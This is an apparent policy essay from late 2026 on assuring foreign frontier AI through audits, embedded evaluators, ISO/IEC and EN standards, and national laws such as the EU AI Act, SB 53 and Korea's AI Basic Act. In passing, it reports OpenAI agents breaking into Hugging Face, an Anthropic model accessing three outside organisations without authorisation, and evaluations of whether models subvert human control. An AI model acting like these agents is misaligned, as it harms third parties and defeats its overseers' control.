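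In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They wanted the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4, the top two levels, not yet feasible, but thought that with prompt investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimated very roughly that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so the main obstacles are a lack of technology, trained people and willingness to be examined.

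Brundage and colleagues think that the top level, AAL-4, would probably need governments to supply legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. This weakens the case for replacing treaties with private audits. A foreign hospital might be satisfied with a private auditor's findings, but a rival state would want more assurance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's role has grown quickly. In 2024 it said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In October 2026 six of its staff moved into Anthropic's offices with what the company calls employee-like access. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions,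 according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

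This is a large improvement on an audit with undisclosed gaps. Still, much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and a second expert opinion would be most valuable in such cases. Readers abroad therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms in more detail, as do passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

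| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, including how far AI speeds up the company's research | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask for confidential details to come out, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
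| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some made public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests work | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

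Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Its staff can ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will report which requests were refused. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because Apollo Research's case for working inside companies was largely about models that the public never sees. Transluce will study at least one such model, but only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

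Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily, but he thinks they clearly fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Anthropic's criteria for independence concern shareholdings and financial or operational dependence, and friendships are harder to write rules for.

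Gyges is right that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges goes too far in calling METR no check at all. He was writing in September, before METR's first report from inside the company, which gave outsiders conclusions they could not have reached alone. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, it would also have to explain why. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditors checked too, by an "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw their accreditation.

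### Insurers, buyers and the border

If companies can refuse audits, supporters of auditing need to explain why companies would agree to them. Brundage, who left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit to promote auditing, expects much of the pressure on companies to come from people with money at risk (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

Suppose the hospital in country B buys insurance against having to suspend its work. The insurer learns that emergency admissions depend on the triage assistant, so it agrees to cover the hospital only if the underlying model is audited. The hospital passes this demand to the vendor, which passes it to the developer in country A. Investors might ask for an audit too. Brundage also thinks shareholders could sue a publicly traded AI company if it had never hired auditors and a safety failure then made its share price fall sharply.

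Public buyers can act more directly by making an audit a condition of sale. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

Most of this pressure has yet to materialize. Kahn cites a specialist AI insurer's donation to Brundage's nonprofit and conversations with insurers, but no case of an insurer refusing to cover an unaudited company. Auditors are also scarce, because AI companies offer high salaries to the people who could do the job. And an insurer that has promised to pay at most $100 million loses no more from a $100 billion accident than from a $100 million one, so insurance is likely to encourage audits for ordinary failures more than for catastrophes.

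Whether a foreign developer complies with purchasing rules depends on how the cost compares with the profit from those sales. Suppose an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million and B's hospitals bring the developer $200,000 a year in profit. The developer would sensibly give up the business, and the vendor would have to find another model. If ten countries of B's size all required an audit and accepted the same report, the developer would risk losing $2 million a year in profit by refusing, so it would probably agree. The buyers would first have to settle which auditors and which level of assurance they would all accept.

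Even then, some developers could opt out and lose little, so the audits would not bind them. A company with a large home market can ignore B's hospitals. A developer that gives away an open-weight model loses no sale when a foreign ministry turns down a product built on it. A company can also keep its most capable model for its own research, where no customer can ask for an audit. The Accord covers training, but it is a promise made in Washington with no penalty for breaking it, and a hospital in B has no contract that would let it enforce that promise.

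## The case for technical standards bodies and accredited certifiers

The hospital in country B already relies on foreign safety checks for much of its equipment, such as the charger for a nurse's laptop. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the safety standard, and a recognised laboratory near the factory tests a sample against it. Under an IEC scheme with more than fifty member countries, certifiers elsewhere accept the laboratory's report and add only the tests their national rules require. The manufacturer pays for one main set of tests instead of a full set for each country, and no world body has to inspect the factory.

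Supporters of technical standards want AI assurances issued in one country to be accepted in others. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC would write the criteria, private certifiers would check companies against them, and national accreditors would check the certifiers. Governments would only have to refer to the standards in their laws and purchasing rules. Peter Cihon made an early case for this in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that the standards bodies were already able to build agreement among experts and spread standards globally, and that other institutions could then enforce standards that were formally voluntary. But he warned that leading AI research organisations were not taking part in the standards work.

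AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Every certified company has faced the same requirements, and none can change them alone. This is a clear advantage over the White House Accord, under which each company sets its own minimum standards.

### How ISO and IEC write a standard

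The members of ISO and IEC are national standards organisations, one for each country. The two bodies work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 has handled AI since 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat. The United States, China, India, Japan and most large European countries are participating members, which have a duty to vote. Companies have no votes, but their engineers join national delegations alongside academics, civil servants and consultants.

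A standard begins as a proposal that the participating members vote on. If enough of them support it and promise to provide experts, a working group writes a draft and the subcommittee comments on it. The draft then goes to all national members for a twelve-week vote. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text still needs technical changes, members vote again on a final draft. The process usually takes about three years.

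If 30 participating countries and 10 others vote on a draft, it needs support from at least 20 of the 30 and fails if 11 or more of the 40 vote against it. So neither the United States nor China can block a text alone, and a text that passes has support well beyond one bloc. There are few other places where experts from both countries routinely settle wording about AI.

But the voting rule also favours requirements that few members object to. Countries can agree fairly easily that a company should assess its risks, but they find it much harder to agree on how many strokes an AI system can acceptably miss. This is probably one reason the best-known AI standard is about how organisations manage AI.

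### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, the triage vendor would write an AI policy, name the people responsible, and assess how its assistant could affect patients. It would review the 38 controls in an annex, such as recording where its data came from, and justify any it left out. It would also have to monitor the assistant's performance, audit itself and respond to problems.

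A certifier then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires competent and impartial auditors but does not specify what an auditor of AI has to know. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets those requirements for certifiers and also covers how much time an audit needs.

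None of this establishes that a model is safe. Suppose the assistant places only 90% of stroke patients in the most urgent group, and the vendor has measured this, recorded it and judged it acceptable under its own criteria. The certifier might question the reasoning, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for stroke triage, so the vendor could still get its certificate. CEPA also reports that AWS, Google and Microsoft have certificates for only parts of their AI operations, so a buyer should check that the certificate covers the product it is buying.

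Defenders can reply that nobody intended management certificates to work alone. Makers of medical devices generally need both a sound quality system and evidence about the device itself, and AI could follow the same pattern. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists standards relevant to European law, including one for measuring how well a system classifies cases, which is the triage assistant's whole job. A laboratory could use such a standard to count missed strokes, but somebody would still have to decide whether 95% is enough, which is as much a medical and political choice as a technical one.

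### From BSI to the global accreditation arrangement

UKAS, Britain's national accreditor, has accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It did so after examining BSI's technical ability and procedures during and after a pilot. BSI is also Britain's member of ISO, and because it sells certification, it has a commercial interest in the standards it helps to write.

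BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that UKAS had accredited it to certify AI management systems, although CEPA dates the decision to January 2026. That month, BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) described the accreditation as the world's first of its kind. But BSI already held a Dutch one, and UKAS says only that BSI was the first to be accredited under UKAS's own process.

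Other national accreditors in turn check UKAS against the standard ISO/IEC 17011. Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran the worldwide arrangements for recognising accreditors' work, ILAC mainly for laboratories and IAF mainly for certifiers. They decided in 2019 to merge, and the first members of their successor, Global ACI, included 156 accreditation bodies, according to the Spanish accreditor ENAC. Existing accreditations remain valid under Global ACI, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

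In March 2026, BSI announced a third accreditation, from the American accreditor ANAB (BSI, 2026), which suggests that one accreditation is not enough everywhere. BSI may need a local accreditor for its offices in each country, but it presumably also expects some customers to prefer an accreditor they know.

Regulators can be harder to persuade than customers. IAF advises them to start referring to the new arrangement in their laws, but each government decides whether to do so. The record of formal agreements between governments is mixed. In 1998 the United States and the European Union signed a mutual recognition agreement for six kinds of product. The parts on electrical safety and medical devices never worked as planned, partly because US regulators were reluctant to rely on European assessors. Regulators may be similarly reluctant to rely on foreign assessments of a triage assistant,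 which resembles a medical device.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The European Union has a well-developed method for giving private standards legal effect. Since 1985, many of its product laws have set broad requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission described the steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission first asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations for a standard. For AI, two of them, CEN and CENELEC, do this work through a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

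Following the standard remains optional, but a company that prefers its own method has to show that the method satisfies the law, and a regulator may disagree. Governments also keep some control over the text. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems, was the first AI standard to get this status. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission's decision to cite it applied from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

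The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage of patients as a high-risk use. If country B were in the EU and the vendor followed EN 18286, B's regulator would presume that the vendor's quality management met Article 17 of the Act. The presumption would not cover how accurately the assistant ranks stroke patients, because accuracy falls under a different article.

Outside the EU, the main legal pressure to use international standards comes from the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. A government that regulates a product must base its rules on any relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health. If a rule follows an international standard, the agreement also presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002, Peru won a case against an EU rule that reserved the name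 "sardines" for a single species, because the EU had not based the rule on an international food standard that allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifying word.

The agreement makes national rules more alike but does not require any country to have them, so a country that lets developers release whatever they like does not breach it. Only governments can bring complaints. A government that loses can usually stall by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019. The agreement covers goods, and lawyers could dispute whether a model that customers use through the internet is one.

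### The late European standards

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the harmonised standards that companies needed to know in detail what to do were not ready. The Commission had first asked for them in 2023. In February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together. By January 2026, as Nannini and colleagues report, only the quality management draft had completed its public consultation. Six other main drafts, on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and bias, had not.

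EU legislators then postponed the duties. The amending law (text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. In the preamble, legislators attribute the delay partly to late standards and partly to national authorities and assessment arrangements being behind schedule.

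Standards bodies are hard to rely on because they work slowly compared with AI development. JTC 21 began work in 2021 and took five years to get its first standard into the Official Journal, while Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about half a year. Drafts can also miss new research. Nannini and colleagues note that the main surveys of attacks on AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software with little supervision, came out too late for the January draft of the cybersecurity standard. If a law cannot take effect until the standards exist, the committee's pace also affects when companies have to obey it. Some committee members work for those companies, which gives them an incentive to delay even if everyone acts in good faith.

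The standards bodies have a reasonable defence for the delays. They started before the legislature had finished the Act, and the Commission replaced its 2023 request with an amended one in 2025. To speed up six of the most delayed drafts, CEN and CENELEC agreed to publish them directly after a successful vote at the consultation stage. They aim to finish by the end of 2026, though the shorter process leaves one less chance to catch mistakes.

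The European Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. A legislature more concerned that its rules start on time could have official specifications ready to apply if a standards committee ran late.

### Two meanings of risk

The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible standard for Article 17 of the EU AI Act and ruled it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. The standard was already available, and adopting it could have saved years.

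ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the vendor expects its assistant to miss two strokes a year in country B and expects to pay little compensation, the risk to the vendor's objectives may be minor. Under the Act's definition, the risk is serious because two patients may die or be left disabled.

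The gap is narrower in practice than the definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assess how its systems affect individuals and society. A certified vendor therefore cannot ignore the two patients. But the vendor decides how much harm is acceptable, and a law meant to protect patients can hardly leave that decision to the vendor. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, yet its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) acknowledged that existing standards do not match the duties in Article 17 as written. BSI may also gain business from a second standard.

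| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | JTC 1/SC 42, with members worldwide | JTC 21, a European committee |
| Intended for | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Risk means | The effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives | Probability and severity of harm, as in the AI Act |
| Legal effect in the EU | None by itself | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

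CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, and thinks small vendors may struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors. Trade rules are unlikely to prevent such duplication, because they let a government depart from an international standard that does not suit its aim. This weakens the original argument, because those setting standards for a large market considered an existing international standard and still wrote their own.

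Europe still draws on international standards, however. The supporting drafts that Nannini and colleagues list include joint ISO/IEC texts on logging and on evaluating language systems. Countries may find it easier to share measurement methods than definitions of acceptable harm. If so, a laboratory in country A could test the assistant once by a shared method, and each country could compare the result with its own pass mark.

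The number of standards is itself a problem. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards that concern AI directly or indirectly. They argue that firms do not know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check compliance. They propose using certification to connect the different rules, which would work only if governments agreed on which certificates to accept.

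### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes made public. The complaint matters because a cited standard has legal effects. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires their disclosure.

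The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

The first reply is valid but limited. People who have never built an AI system would probably write poor tests for one. The questionnaire is weaker evidence, because a count of experts does not show who has time to draft text and attend every meeting. "Independents" might also include consultants with industry clients. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the results are behind a login and the membership list omits professional affiliations. The Commission holds no official figures, so the critics cannot easily prove their charge either.

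Other groups have some influence. An association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But EU grants to the four official groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment total only about €4.2 million a year. That money has to cover standards on every subject, and a large AI company could easily match it.

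In an April 2026 letter, the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, credited the Commission's efforts at inclusion but thought that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing affiliations and minutes would take little effort and would let outsiders judge the charge of industry dominance for themselves.

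### The model underneath the product

More openness would not widen what the standards cover. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as the finished triage assistant. General-purpose models, including the one the vendor rents, come under separate rules and a code of practice. The amended Act requires the developer and the vendor to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. The agreement could give the vendor useful test results, but not a harmonised standard for judging them.

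A certifier could approve a vendor's procedures and test results for an AI triage assistant even if nobody had checked the model against any shared standard. A laptop charger doesn't have this problem, because a laboratory can test the whole device.

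## The case for large markets setting rules for everyone who sells there

If country B belongs to the European Union, the developer whose model runs inside the triage assistant already has legal duties there, although it has no office in B and has never dealt with the hospital. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand the developer's documents, test its model and fine it, without needing a treaty with country A.

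Supporters of this approach argue that a government controlling entry to a rich market can act while others are still negotiating, because it already has courts, officials and the power to keep a product out. A private audit requires the company's invitation and a treaty requires the consent of rival states, but a market rule applies to any company that wants to sell there. The rule may also benefit people in countries without any AI law, if developers find it cheaper to run one safety process that meets the strictest law than to run several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of one market's rules to other countries the "Brussels effect".

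### How the EU AI Act reaches a developer abroad

The AI Act applies to a developer, wherever it is based, once it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. This means supplying the model there for the first time in the course of business, whether it is sold or given away. The Act also covers foreign providers of AI systems if organisations in the EU use the output, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for Chinese business readers (高, 2026). So the triage vendor could keep its servers in country A, send the hospital only a ranking of patients, and still come under the Act.

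Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, the developer counts as having placed the model on the EU market if the vendor builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. This applies even though the developer dealt only with the vendor, another company in A. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU in its terms, but then the vendor takes on the duties of the model's provider.

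A developer from outside the EU generally has to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before its model enters the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. It must also resign, and tell the authorities why, if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the law. EU officials can therefore demand the documentation from an office within the EU, even though they cannot search the developer's offices abroad.

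The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites public estimates that about eighteen models had passed that threshold by May 2026.

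The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the developer must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. This duty can begin before release, when outsiders would otherwise have no way of knowing that the model exists.

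### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties broadly, and the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard for models exists, a company that follows the code can use it as evidence that it meets its duties. Following the code gives less protection than the presumption of conformity that comes with a standard such as EN 18286. A company that does not sign has to show its own method is adequate.

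The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model, but the code requires outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a developer can do without them only if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find adequate experts. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply to many developers.

According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign, and the first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese company. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust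 and told the others to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these fail, it can use what Christoph describes as a sequence of powers.

- It can require documents and information.
- If these are insufficient, or if the Office's panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. They can ask for access to the model and even its source code.
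- It can require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the worst case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

If a developer offers a remedy during the talks, the Commission can make it legally binding and close the case. This could strengthen the company commitments described earlier. Anthropic can revise its capability thresholds when it likes, but it would risk a fine if it dropped one that the Commission had made binding.

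The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, since 3% would be only €3 million. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, warns clients that ignoring a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model can itself lead to a fine. Without that penalty, a developer with a serious fault to hide would do better to withhold information.

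The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls this threat new in connection with actual incidents.

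Those incidents were the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them questions, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By late November it had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These requests use only the mildest of the Office's powers.

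Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Hugging Face agents ran on experimental models, and the Act applies mainly once a model is placed on the market. The Commission can argue that some duties begin during development. If it loses that argument, the Act will be weakest before release, when Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks.

### California, New York and Illinois

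The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, but three states have passed their own. Most duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a safety framework, and it must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The company does not have to hire outside evaluators, but if any took part, it must disclose how much they were involved.

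SB 53 makes it an offence to mislead the public about the framework, so a company now takes a legal risk by breaking promises it could once break without penalty. But the company still writes those promises itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could lawfully declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". It could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against fixing a list of tests in statute, but a legislature could still require the framework to be reasonable without specifying the tests.

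New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mostly follows California's law, although campaigners had praised an earlier version for requiring reasonable safety protocols. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a large foreign developer with customers there has to comply. To operate in the state, the developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, but other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

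Illinois's law, which starts on 1 January 2027, adds an outside check. From 2028, a large developer must pay for an annual independent audit and publish a redacted report, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that New York had passed a similar requirement and then removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. The Illinois auditor examines whether the company obeyed the Act and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

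The fines are small for companies of this size. One with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, while 3% of its revenue would be $300 million. In Illinois, the penalty for skipping a first audit could roughly equal the cost of an AAL-2 audit, which Brundage and colleagues expect to be $1 million or more.

The compute threshold may also leave out important models. Only three models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, were above 10^26 operations in May 2026, according to estimates that CSIS cites. The laws also count the computing used for later fine-tuning, and developers rarely publish their totals, so outsiders cannot be sure which developers the laws cover.

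California and New York also define an incident narrowly. They require a report when a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have hurt nobody physically, so it might qualify only under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt.

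In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If California wins, a large market will have disciplined a developer without relying on an AI statute.

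### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Foreign companies above a certain size, such as those with a million daily users there, must appoint a domestic representative. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce the risks and report to the science ministry. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and they have further duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical devices. The law encourages but does not require outside certification. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any.

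China controls entry more directly. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the mainland public has had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document used in the filing process sets numerical pass marks, which the European and American laws lack. Reviewers must find at least 90% of sampled answers acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. These marks are as precise as the stroke standard, but they concern forbidden content, much of it political, so a hospital could learn little from them about medical accuracy.

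Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required providers to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. The authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the 2023 rules. But those rules do not apply to a company that offers nothing to the public in mainland China. A Chinese vendor could therefore sell a triage assistant only to hospitals in country B without going through the filing process.

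| Law | Status in December 2026 | Foreign developers it reaches | Outside check | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026; models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Anyone who places a model on the EU market | The AI Office can test a model; the code usually requires outside evaluators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal |
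| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | Optional, but the company must disclose it | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Frontier developers with a model operating even partly in the state | Optional, but the company must disclose it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
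| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Companies whose AI affects the Korean market or users | Voluntary certification | 30 million won |
| China's filing and labelling rules | In force since 2023 and 2025 | Services for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing with the authorities | Blocking of foreign services |

### The bills in Congress

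A federal law could replace the state laws or go well beyond them, and the proposals differ mainly on who would evaluate the models. Federal testing is currently voluntary, and an executive order in June 2026 kept it that way. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

The White House wants Congress to pass a light national framework that overrides burdensome state laws. If Congress copied SB 53, developers would have to disclose what outside evaluators did but would not have to use any. The federal law would also end the Illinois audits if it overrode them.

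In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter bill. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced model, and fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying one without doing so. A year later, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At the maximum rate, a violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, far more than under any of the state laws.

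Both bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before the new one meets in January 2027. If they lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The prospects for the states' laws are also uncertain. CSIS reports that the administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and has considered withholding federal funds from states whose laws it finds onerous.

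### Conflicting rules

So far, most differences between governments' rules for AI developers are only inconvenient, although critics of market rules worry that developers will face incompatible demands. California allows 15 days to report a critical incident and New York 72 hours, while the EU code allows between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. A company that reports everything within two days meets all three deadlines, except that California and New York require a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found the same four duties in all of them: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. It attributes this mostly to the same experts and companies having worked on many of the texts, and doubts that it was a Brussels effect.

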